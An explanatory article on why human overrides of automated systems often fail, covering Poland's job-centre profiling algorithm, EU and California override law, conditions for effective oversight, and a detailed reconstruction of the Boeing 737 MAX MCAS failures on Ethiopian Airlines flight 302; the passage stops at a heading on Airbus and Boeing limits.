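# Overrides in automated systems: why people who may overrule a machine often cannot, do not, or have never tried

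## What an override is and what has to happen for one to work

A person overrides an automated system by rejecting, changing, reversing or stopping what it recommends or does. Pilots override flight computers, doctors override drug warnings, and loan officers override credit scores. Engineers and lawmakers rely on overrides as a safeguard, reasoning that a machine's errors are acceptable as long as somebody can correct them. Whether that person can do so depends on the design of the controls, the time available, the organisation's rules and their own knowledge.

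Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Staff could accept or refuse the computer's result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's plan to scrap the system, early statistics showed that staff refused it in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason was that they were too busy to examine each case closely. They also worried about getting into trouble with their supervisors if anyone challenged a decision afterwards, so the low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the algorithm was good. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, according to EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet, reported in January 2018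 that the rules themselves made it difficult to change a person's category.

### Four kinds of override

A person who rejects a recommendation acts before it takes effect, as when a doctor dismisses a drug warning or a recruiter interviews an applicant whom the software ranked low. A reviewer is a person who decides case by case whether to accept a system's recommendations.

Reversing a decision comes after the output has had consequences, as when an official restores a benefit that a program cut off or a bank reopens an application it refused. By then some of the harm has happened, and often the affected person has had to complain before anybody looked at the case.

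Stopping a system calls for less judgement. A worker who sees a factory robot swing towards a colleague only needs to know that it must stop, not what it should have done. But stopping has to be safe, and an aircraft cannot safely stop in flight. Its pilot is an operator, a person who supervises a running machine and can take over from it. Taking over means doing the machine's task by hand, often from the moment the machine gets it wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX had a procedure for this, but it proved very hard to carry out in flight. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

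Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly distinguish handover, in which people take control when a system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do, from error detection, in which they identify inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. They consider error detection more demanding. That is plausible for a reviewer looking for subtle errors in a stack of files, but it seems doubtful for a pilot with seconds to regain control. Their concept of human oversight is broader than override because it also includes monitoring a system, escalating a case and retraining the model.

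A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve its output, or can change it, before it takes effect. If approval is required, the output waits until the person acts. If the output goes ahead unless someone objects, any error the person overlooks gets through. This difference shrinks when approving takes one click but refusing means filling out a form.

Designers can also restrict what the person may do. A soft limit is one the person can pass with extra effort, force or a stated reason. For example, a prescribing program might accept an unusual dose once the doctor has typed in an explanation. A hard limit, called a hard stop in clinical software, is one the person cannot pass with the ordinary controls. Whoever installs a hard limit deliberately removes the override, usually because they believe people would use it wrongly more often than correctly.

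Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. Experiments have found it even among experienced professionals. The EDPS concludes that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

People also make the opposite mistake, overriding a recommendation that was right. This is a false override, whereas a correct override replaces a wrong recommendation with a better decision. The override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that people override, counts both, so Poland's rate of just under 1 in 100 means little without the reasons for those overrides.

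### The right to override in law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most detailed provision. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness is also high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes for the leasing trade.

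Paragraph 4, in the consolidated wording that appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider, roughly the company that develops the system, to supply it in a form that lets the people who oversee it understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The paragraph therefore covers rejecting, reversing and stopping, but it covers taking over the task only if the general wording about intervening is read to include it.

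Providers must enable everything on this list only "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, analysed the text shortly before its adoption and concluded that not every high-risk system will need every measure, so somebody has to work out case by case which ones apply. They also found that the list mixes concrete requirements, such as a stop button, with ones that leave wide room for interpretation, such as "properly understand".

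Paragraph 4 therefore requires the product to make an override possible. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither provision sets a minimum review time per case, a maximum number of cases per day, or a way to demonstrate that the override works on an ordinary working day. Article 14(1) does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a court could interpret that word as requiring much more. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to interpret it, because the Act gives too little guidance on what makes oversight effective in a given case.

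Paragraph 5 is more specific. A deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. For high-risk AI embedded in products covered by EU product-safety law, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

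Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, paragraph 3 requires it to safeguard at least the person's right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

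The right in Article 22(3) therefore belongs to the person affected by the decision, who can typically use it to initiate a reversal. The article does not specify what the employee who carries out the intervention must be able to see, how long the review should take, or whether the employee has the authority to change the result. Article 22 also applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if an employee approves every output, the organisation can argue that the article does not apply. This is one of the questions behind the court rulings on credit scores.

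Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other relevant information such as personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

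That last rule goes further than the European provisions, because a reviewer's negative finding binds the employer with respect to the output, though the employer may still dismiss the person on other evidence. The requirements for the review itself are much looser. The act sets no minimum time for it and does not require the reviewer to be trained or to be independent of the manager who wants the dismissal. It bans retaliation against employees who use their rights under the act, complain or help to enforce it, but it does not expressly mention a reviewer who declines to corroborate the output. The reviewer may also use only the data that produced the output, in which case an error in those data will probably go unnoticed.

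There is also some doubt about when an employer owes a review. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the statute does not define "primarily relies", and the article predicts litigation over the phrase. Once someone has shown that a system played a part in the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

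### What the person needs

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They identify four conditions a person must meet to be able to do that.

The first is the power to intervene, which they call causal power. The person must be able to establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". How much power is sufficient varies. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for software that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the ranking. A person who can only watch lacks this power, as does a person who has only what the group calls pseudo-options, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or raising objections that nobody in the office takes into account. An unattractive option, such as halting an entire production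 line, is still a real one.

To override a system effectively, a person needs access to relevant information, or epistemic access, defined as "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They have to know, though not perfectly, what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do.

The third condition is agency, which Sterz and colleagues call self-control and define narrowly as a person's ability to choose any course of action open to them and follow through with it. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the overseer lacks self-control in this sense, through no fault of character. Finally, the person needs fitting intentions: they must want to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. An admissions officer who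 used the override to disadvantage applicants of colour would have power, knowledge and self-control, but would make matters worse.

It is unclear which of the four conditions fails when someone is afraid to override. The EDPS, which restates the conditions in plainer language, says an operator who holds back for fear of the consequences lacks a sense of agency. Sterz and colleagues discuss a reviewer who has to file a report after every override and lets a bad output stand for lack of a good explanation, and they class this as a problem of intentions. The classification affects the remedy, because someone who sees a problem of intentions will be inclined to train or replace the reviewer, while someone who sees a loss of agency will look at how the organisation treats people who disagree. Loss of agency fits the Polish job centres better, since the pressure came from supervisors and managers.

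The group argues that power, knowledge and self-control together are enough to make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. A person who lacks any of the three is therefore not responsible, even if the responsibility is in their job description. Gaube and colleagues warn of people being held responsible for preventing harm without the agency to prevent it, and they call the result an illusion of human control.

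Sterz and colleagues concede that "sufficient" and "fitting", as used in the four conditions, have no fixed threshold. They reasonably argue that a robot cell and a welfare office need different things, but the vagueness means that two inspectors could apply the conditions to the same office and disagree. The paper is also conceptual, and the group acknowledges that its account of which working conditions help or hinder oversight still needs considerable empirical research.

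### The steps of an override

The conditions describe a person and a position, but an override happens in steps. The person has to notice that something is wrong and correctly judge what the error is and what to do instead. They have to be willing to act, and the organisation has to permit it. The control has to work when they use it, and all of this has to happen before the harm occurs.

A person's ability to notice and judge a problem depends on access to information. Agency and intentions affect whether the person is willing to override the system, while power to intervene concerns both permission and the control itself. Time affects all of these. Sterz and colleagues observe that a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and that a person may not manage to press the button if the option to override lasts only a split second.

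A step can only help if every earlier step has succeeded. The chance that the whole override succeeds is therefore the product of the conditional chances:

P(success) = P(notice) × P(judge correctly, given notice) × P(willing and permitted, given the steps before) × P(control works, given the steps before) × P(in time, given the steps before)

This is the chain rule of probability. It holds exactly, even if the steps are not independent, as long as each figure is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

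| Step | Chance, given success so far | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the error | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Judges it correctly | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Is willing and permitted to act | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Has a control that works | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Acts in time | 0.9 | 0.43 |

The chance that all five steps succeed is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.43. This person therefore corrects fewer than half of the machine's errors, even though none of the five figures is alarming by itself. For five equally reliable steps to all succeed nine times in ten, each would have to succeed about 98 per cent of the time.

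The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so in the example no improvement to the other four steps can lift the total above 0.7. In three cases out of ten, a person who has noticed and understood the error does not act or is not allowed to. A perfect control would raise the total from 0.43 to 0.45. Raising willingness and permission from 0.7 to 0.9, which is more a job for managers than for engineers, would raise it to 0.55.

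Measuring each step separately and multiplying the averages can give the wrong success rate for an override. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all shifts are quiet and half are busy. Noticing the error and acting in time each succeed 95 per cent of the time on quiet shifts and 55 per cent on busy ones, independently of each other within a shift. Each step then succeeds 75 per cent of the time on average, and multiplying those averages gives 56 per cent. The true rate is 60 per cent, because a person who has noticed the error is more likely to be on a quiet shift and so more likely to act in time. On busy shifts, the two steps together succeed only 30 per cent of the time. If errors are also more common on busy shifts, the overall rate is below 60 per cent.

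The Polish system presented its results in ways that made their accuracy hard for advisers to assess, according to the EDPS, and the advisers had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Fear and prohibitions made them less willing to override, and heavy workloads took up the time they needed to do it. They did have the option to refuse the result on the screen, although the rules then made it difficult to change the category. An inspector who checked only for that option would have found it and missed the other obstacles. In *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) identified four types of factor that shape how front-line staff oversee an algorithm: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

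The model simplifies by treating each step as either a success or a failure. In practice, people notice errors late, half understand them, or try a control twice, and each delay leaves less time for the remaining steps. The model also assumes that the output is wrong, so it gives only the chance that a person corrects an error. A reviewer who rejected every output would let no errors through but would also discard every correct output, so false overrides need to be counted as well as correct ones.

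## The Boeing 737 MAX: an override that was too hard to operate

The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had several ways to stop a faulty automatic system from pushing the nose down. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after beginning take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. Its pilots had switched the faulty system off 38 seconds after it first acted, but they then could not move the control they needed to undo what it had done.

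### What MCAS did

The elevators and the horizontal stabilizer, both on the tail, raise and lower an airliner's nose. Pilots move the elevators directly with the control column. The elevators are attached to the stabilizer, a larger surface whose angle sets the aircraft's trim. An aircraft is in trim when it holds its attitude without anyone pushing or pulling on the column. If the stabilizer is at the wrong angle, which is called mistrim, a pilot has to keep pushing or pulling on the column to counter it.

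On the 737, a single electric motor moves the stabilizer. The cockpit indicator shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, where 4 is neutral and lower numbers mean more nose-down. Flight 302 took off with the stabilizer at 5.6 units.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could command this motor. It was part of the aircraft's speed trim system and improved handling at certain speeds and angles of attack, according to *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report to the US Federal Aviation Administration. The angle of attack is the angle at which air meets the wing, and if it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report on flight 302, explains that MCAS made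 the column heavier to pull as the aircraft neared a stall, which was one of the cues that warned the pilot.

MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the measured angle of attack was high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one. When it activated, it moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second, normally for about nine seconds, or roughly 2.4 degrees in total. It moved the stabilizer by this amount regardless of its starting position.

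MCAS stopped when the pilot pressed the electric trim switch and reset when the pilot released it. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS began moving the nose down again. In a real approach to a stall, lowering the nose would have reduced the reading and ended the sequence. A broken sensor kept showing a high angle whatever the aircraft did, so MCAS activated again five seconds after each correction, however brief.

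### Three ways to counter it

The electric trim switches on the control wheels were the quickest remedy. Pressing them nose-up interrupted MCAS and drove the stabilizer back without disabling any other control. It did not disable MCAS either, so the pilot had to keep trimming until the column felt light, and again after every new activation. On flight 302 it took nine seconds of nose-up trim to undo about seven seconds of MCAS. MCAS could also move the stabilizer further nose-down than the pilots' switches could. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-8 (MAX) Registered ET-AVJ* (2020) gives Boeing's nose-down limit for electric trim with the flaps up as 3.85 units, and MCAS went well past it.

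The cutout switches disconnected the electric motor that moved the stabilizer. This stopped MCAS for as long as the switches stayed in the cutout position, but it also disabled the pilots' electric trim and left the stabilizer where it was. A pilot who trimmed the aircraft electrically before using the switches had a manageable aircraft, but one who used them first was left with all of the mistrim and could remove it only by turning the trim wheel by hand.

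The override was the trim wheel, which sits in the cockpit, has a large rim and a fold-out handle, and moves the stabilizer without electricity. About 15 turns change the trim by one unit. The wheel gets harder to turn as the air presses harder on the tail, and a pilot who pulls the column to keep the nose up adds to this load. Lemme, a former Boeing employee interviewed soon after the Ethiopian crash for The Air Current's *vestigal design issue clouds 737 max crash investigations*, pointed to this problem but did not link it to the accident.

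Boeing's training manual did address heavy loads on the stabilizer, in a passage that AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces among extracts from the final report. According to the manual, correcting the mistrim may take both pilots, and in extreme cases they may have to relieve the loads aerodynamically first. One way to do this, which pilots call the roller coaster, is to ease off the column, let the nose drop and turn the trim wheel while the load is lower. The aircraft loses height during the manoeuvre, so it needs more altitude than it has just after takeoff.

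### Ethiopian Airlines 302, minute by minute

The captain, who was flying, had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer had 361 hours in total. Times are in UTC, as the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reported them from the flight data and voice recorders.

At 05:38:44, just after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor began to give wrong readings. It soon showed 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor showed about 15. The captain's column started to shake, the standard warning of a stall, and kept shaking until near the end of the flight. His instruments began to show a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's. He tried twice to engage the autopilot without success. A third attempt at 05:39:23 worked, but the autopilot disconnected by itself after about half a minute. The crew had meanwhile begun to retract the flaps.

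The flaps reached the up position at 05:40:00, and MCAS activated. In nine seconds it moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1, while the captain pulled on the column with about 90 pounds (41 kilograms) of force. At 05:40:14 he pressed the electric trim switches for about two seconds, which brought the stabilizer back only to 2.3.

MCAS activated again at 05:40:22. Six seconds later the captain trimmed nose-up for nine seconds, which cut the activation short and returned the stabilizer to 2.3 units. The first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and the crew most likely moved them to cutout at about 05:40:38. Five seconds later the computer issued another nose-down command, but the stabilizer did not move.

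The override had stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer, but the stabilizer was now stuck 3.3 units below its take-off setting. The aircraft was 1,500 feet above the airfield, flying at 332 knots (about 615 kilometres an hour), with its engines still at take-off power.

For the next two and a half minutes the crew pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and sank when only one did. At 05:41:21 the speed passed 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, and a warning sounded for the rest of the flight.

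At 05:41:47 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer replied that it was not and offered to try it manually. The voice recorder picked up a click like the trim wheel's handle folding out, and a few seconds later the first officer said that this was not working either. The captain, who needed his strength on the column, told him to "keep with me". To turn the wheel, the first officer would probably have needed the captain's help, or at least both of his own hands.

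The crew asked to return to the airport, and at 05:43:04 the captain said that the pitch was not enough. Four seconds later he said "Put them up", and the recorder recorded a click like the one the cutout switches make. At about 05:43:11 it logged two short nose-up inputs from the electric trim switches, which it can do only when the cutout switches are back in their normal position. The stabilizer was still at 2.3 units.

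Restoring power to the motor gave the crew back the only trim control they could physically operate, but also allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer again. At 05:43:21, about five seconds after the last short trim input, MCAS ran for about five seconds and moved the stabilizer to 1 unit. The nose dropped from slightly above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below it in three and a half seconds. The pilots kept pulling. The bureau gives their peak force as 110 pounds in its summary and 180 pounds in its history of the flight. The recordings end at about 05:43:44, with the nose more than 40 degrees down and the speed at 500 knots.

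### How far the trim wheel would turn

In July 2019 the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau ran three sessions in a MAX training simulator in Addis Ababa, using the accident flight's weight, balance and weather. With the cutout applied at the accident flight's trim and thrust, two pilots pulling together raised the nose by 5 to 10 degrees, but they found the force unbearable for the time they had to hold it. In another attempt, with the stabilizer at 2.3 units, a pilot tried and failed to return and land using only the elevators and manually adjusted thrust.

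The investigators then tested the wheel. They first trimmed the simulator for level flight at 10,000 feet and noted the setting at which it flew hands-off: 6.8 units at 220 knots, 6.2 at 250 and 5.3 at 300. Mistrim is the difference between that setting and the actual one. One pilot held the aircraft level with the column while the other tried to turn the wheel twice. When one pilot could not move the wheel, both tried together.

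| Stabilizer setting | 220 knots | 250 knots | 300 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 units | Two turns, with some difficulty (mistrim 2.3) | No result given (mistrim 1.7) | No result given (mistrim 0.8) |
| 3.5 units | Great difficulty, two turns not completed (mistrim 3.3) | No result given (mistrim 2.7) | No result given (mistrim 1.8) |
| 2.5 units | Barely moved, one turn not completed (mistrim 4.3) | Did not move (mistrim 3.7) | Did not move (mistrim 2.8) |

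The stabilizer on flight 302 stood at about 2.5 units when the first officer tried the wheel, and the aircraft was flying faster than any speed in the table. The investigators calculated that the crew would have needed about 40 turns of the wheel to return the stabilizer to neutral. In the simulator, two pilots could not complete one turn from that setting even at 220 knots.

The results also show that speed matters apart from the amount of mistrim. With a mistrim of 3.3 units at 220 knots, the wheel turned with great difficulty, but with only 2.8 units at 300 knots it did not move at all. This is in tension with a passage of the final report, reproduced by AeroInside, which attributes the heavy wheel to the load from the pulled column rather than to airspeed, because the wheel was extremely hard to turn at both 340 and 220 knots. Probably the wheel was close to unusable at the accident's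 trim setting at any speed the investigators tried, and high speed made it worse.

Slowing down would have made the wheel easier to turn, but the pilots would also have had to turn it more. A slower aircraft needs a more nose-up stabilizer to fly level, so the same setting is further out of trim. The investigators calculated that moving the stabilizer from 2.5 units to the hands-off setting would take 42 turns of the wheel at 300 knots and 64.5 at 220.

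These ratings are pilots' judgements in a simulator, so they are only as good as its model of the forces. In December 2019 the investigators went to Seattle to measure the forces on a Boeing test rig that reproduces the flight controls. Magnis (2020), in *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, a post on a pilots' forum, quotes the results from the interim report:

- On the ground, turning the wheel took about 9 pounds, and it was easy.
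- At 250 knots and in trim, it took about 15 pounds, which was manageable with one hand.
- At 340 knots and in trim, it took 21 pounds. The wheel moved in jerks, and the effort affected the speech of the person turning it.
- At 340 knots and 1.5 units out of trim, it took 30 to 40 pounds. Nobody could turn it with one hand. With two hands it was possible but awkward.

The rig could not simulate a mistrim greater than 1.5 units. The accident flight's mistrim was about 2.5 units at 340 knots, so the investigators could not measure the force the first officer faced. They agreed it would have been higher than at 1.5 units.

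Up to 250 knots, the training simulator felt much like the rig. But at 340 knots, even with the aircraft in trim, the wheel was harder to turn on the rig than in the simulator. A pilot who had practised with the wheel in a simulator at ordinary speeds would therefore have had little reason to expect what happened at 340 knots. The training simulator in Addis Ababa did make the wheel immovable at a large mistrim, but a crew would learn that only if an instructor set up such a mistrim.

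### What Boeing assumed and what pilots knew

Boeing's safety case for certifying the MAX relied on pilots responding to an unwanted stabilizer movement within about four seconds, an assumption in line with US guidance. MCAS moves the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, and completes a full activation after ten seconds.

Boeing had seen a response that slow. The *Final Committee Report* from the US House Transportation Committee's investigation discusses a test scenario in which one of Boeing's test pilots took ten seconds to respond to MCAS, with an outcome labelled "catastrophic". One pilot's slow response cannot establish how long most crews would take, but it did show that the outcome depended heavily on the assumed response time and that even a Boeing test pilot could exceed it.

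The times from flight 302 are longer still, depending on what counts as a response. The captain was pulling on the column throughout. He first used the electric trim 14 seconds after MCAS began to move the stabilizer, and the crew used the cutout switches after 38 seconds. When MCAS activated again, he took six seconds to start trimming, although he had already felt it once.

According to the contributing factors in the Ethiopian final report, as listed by AeroInside, Boeing considered an uncommanded MCAS activation in its hazard assessment but assumed that pilots would recognise it and deal with it using the column, electric trim and the existing runaway-stabilizer checklist. Boeing did not evaluate all the alerts that could accompany the fault. On flight 302 these included a shaking column, mismatched speed and altitude readings on the two sides, and a ground-proximity warning, so a test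 of MCAS activation alone would have been much easier than the real event.

Pilots had also not learned that MCAS existed. The computer-based course that Boeing prepared for pilots moving from the older 737 to the MAX did not cover it, and Boeing had not designed any simulator training for an unwanted activation. The captain of flight 302 had taken this course in July 2018, three months before the Lion Air crash.

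After that crash, on 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that required crews to follow a revised runaway-stabilizer procedure under certain conditions. This was an interim measure, and the FAA told Boeing to address the software. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training. So for four months, the main protection against a known fault was an override that pilots did not have to practise.

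The instructions left the order of actions unclear. Boeing noted in its bulletin that pilots could use electric trim to bring the aircraft to neutral before moving the cutout switches. The Ethiopian investigators found that this matched neither the checklist nor the training, in which pilots used the cutout immediately and then corrected the trim with the wheel. They also say that Ethiopian Airlines asked Boeing questions after the Lion Air crash, one of which could have led to clearer guidance, but that Boeing did not clarify the point.

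French investigators also faulted the airline for distributing the MCAS information only through an app on the pilots' electronic flight bags, according to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*. The app could not assess whether pilots had understood what they read, so the airline could not be sure that its crews knew the procedure.

### The dispute over the crew

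The Ethiopian final report gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS after a faulty sensor reading, and describes the activation as unrecoverable. All the contributing factors it lists concern the aircraft's design, its documentation or the training Boeing provided.

The US National Transportation Safety Board took part in the investigation and disagreed with parts of this account. The Ethiopian bureau left the board's comments out of the final report, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself. It accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down. But in a passage quoted by Aviation Week, it argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by applying the procedures of the time appropriately. That would have meant trimming electrically until the column forces eased and reducing thrust before the speed became excessive.

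The flight data support this argument. Electric trim worked every time the captain used it while the motor had power, and his nine-second input fully cancelled the preceding activation. He stopped trimming while still pulling with about 80 pounds of force, and the Ethiopian investigators themselves say the reason is unknown. Neither pilot reduced the thrust, although the speed exceeded the maximum for more than two minutes. After the crew restored power at the end, they again trimmed only briefly. People who tried to repeat the crew's actions in Boeing's engineering simulator said it felt instinctive to keep trimming until the forces were gone.

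The French air accident investigators accepted the Ethiopian analysis of MCAS but asked for more attention to how the crew performed, particularly before MCAS first activated (BEA, 2023). AirlineRatings lists insufficient electric trim and the failure to reduce thrust among the factors the French identified. The investigators believed that these two factors together made the forces on both the column and the wheel unmanageable.

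The Ethiopian pilots' actions depended on what they could perceive and what they had been trained to do. Pilots usually trim for two or three seconds at a time, and the captain's first input was about that long. The crew followed the checklist and quickly reached the cutout. The autothrottle should have reduced thrust, but bad sensor data prevented this without any warning to the crew. The captain's display marked his airspeed as dangerously low even as the number it showed kept rising, and his control column warned of a stall. Both warnings discourage a pilot from reducing power.

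People in an engineering simulator in December 2019 also knew which fault was coming. They found long trim inputs instinctive, which shows that the technique is easy for someone who understands the problem. This is weak evidence of how easy it was for pilots who had perhaps read one bulletin and were meeting the fault for the first time at low altitude.

The NTSB and the Ethiopian investigators also disagree about documentation and about what broke the sensor. The NTSB called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. That correction is fair, but it does not answer the criticism of the training. The NTSB also concluded that the sensor's vane broke off when it hit something, most likely a bird. The Ethiopian investigators found no bird remains beside the runway and pointed to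 earlier electrical faults on the aircraft. The cause of the fault matters for deciding who was responsible, but it has little effect on whether pilots could deal with it.

The House committee bases its case mostly on what happened before the flight: Boeing's test scenario, the decision to leave MCAS out of the information for pilots, and the warnings that the company received. It calls the argument over pilots' reactions a "blame game". The evidence shows that Boeing had reason to doubt its assumption about pilots before anyone died, which is easy to overlook in a debate about blaming the pilots. It does not show that the Ethiopian crew chose the best actions.

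The US and Ethiopian positions conflict less than they seem to. Judging by the flight data, a crew that trimmed long enough and reduced thrust early would probably have survived, so "unrecoverable" is too strong for the first minute after MCAS activated. But the wheel tests suggest that the crew's procedure could no longer work once they had used the cutout with the trim at 2.3 units and passed 340 knots. A safeguard has to work for most of the crews who may need it, and the NTSB's argument shows only that this one could have worked for this crew.

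### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to return to service in November 2020. In the summary of its review, the FAA (2020) changed the pilots' role by requiring that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, and Boeing changed the software so that a faulty sensor should not activate it. An alert that warns pilots when the two sensors disagree also became standard. Before, the alert worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display, which Ethiopian Airlines had not.

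MCAS can now activate only once for each period of high angle of attack, and the angle has to return to a low value before MCAS can activate again. A pilot's use of the trim switch therefore no longer resets MCAS for another nose-down movement. With this change alone, MCAS would have trimmed flight 302 nose-down only once, by about 2.5 units, and the captain's later nose-up trim would have lasted.

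Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that the elevators have enough travel left for the pilot to control the aircraft's pitch with the column. Before the redesign, several activations could together move the stabilizer too far for the elevators alone to counter, as the attempt to land the simulator in Addis Ababa showed.

The cap reduces reliance on the override because the pilot has less to do immediately. Under the old design, a crew had to recognise the fault among several alarms, choose between two sets of switches and use them in the right order, all before speed and mistrim made the trim wheel immovable. With the cap, a pilot who has not yet identified the fault can keep the nose up by pulling on the column, which pilots do without a checklist. The pilot must still correct the trim but has more time to do it. The cap restricts the automation, unlike flight envelope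 protection, which restricts what the pilot can command.

The review also found another possible failure in the flight control computers, which was extremely unlikely but would have required the pilots to respond in time. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops faulty stabilizer commands from the computers, so handling this failure no longer depends on the pilots' reaction time either.

Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures and proposed additional pilot training. The runaway-stabilizer checklist now notes that reducing airspeed lowers the load on the stabilizer and can make manual trim easier, which agrees with the simulator results. None of the seven corrective actions in the FAA's list changes the trim wheel. Crews should be much less likely to need the wheel at a large mistrim, but a crew that does will still have to turn it about 15 times for each unit of trim, with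 as much force as the air load on the tail requires.

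## Aircraft that limit or resist the pilot's override

Unlike the cap on MCAS, the limits built into many airliners restrict the pilot. If a pilot commands a nose-up movement that would stall the aircraft, the flight control computers may not carry it out, which usually prevents an accident. But when the computers receive false data, the pilot has to correct them through controls they govern.

### Flight envelope protection

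In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which work out how far to move the elevators and other control surfaces. Software can therefore change the pilot's command before the surfaces move. All modern fly-by-wire airliners have some form of flight envelope protection, which is software that keeps the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it can fly safely.

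The flight control computers continually compare measurements of the aircraft's state with stored limits. On the Airbus A330, they guard against too high an angle of attack, too much load on the structure, extreme pitch or bank, and excessive speed, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on a Qantas accident. The sidestick works normally well inside the limits, but near a limit it loses its effect in the dangerous direction. A pilot who holds the stick fully back gets the largest angle of attack that the software allows. If the measured angle still exceeds a set threshold, the computers lower the nose.

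A control law is the set of rules that turns the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. When sensors or computers fail, an Airbus switches to a simpler law with fewer protections.

| Control law | When it applies | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No serious failures detected | All protections work |
| Alternate | Certain failures in the flight controls or related systems | Some protections, including the one against a high angle of attack, are lost; others work differently |
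| Direct | Further failures | None; the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick and pedals |

This gives the pilot more authority as the computers lose reliable data, but it does so during a failure. In June 2009, ice probably blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, another A330. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft went into alternate law, which removed the stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft without recognising the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

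The change of law also depends on the computers detecting the failure. If false data look valid, the aircraft stays in normal law and the protections respond to a danger that does not exist.

### Hard limits at Airbus, soft limits at Boeing

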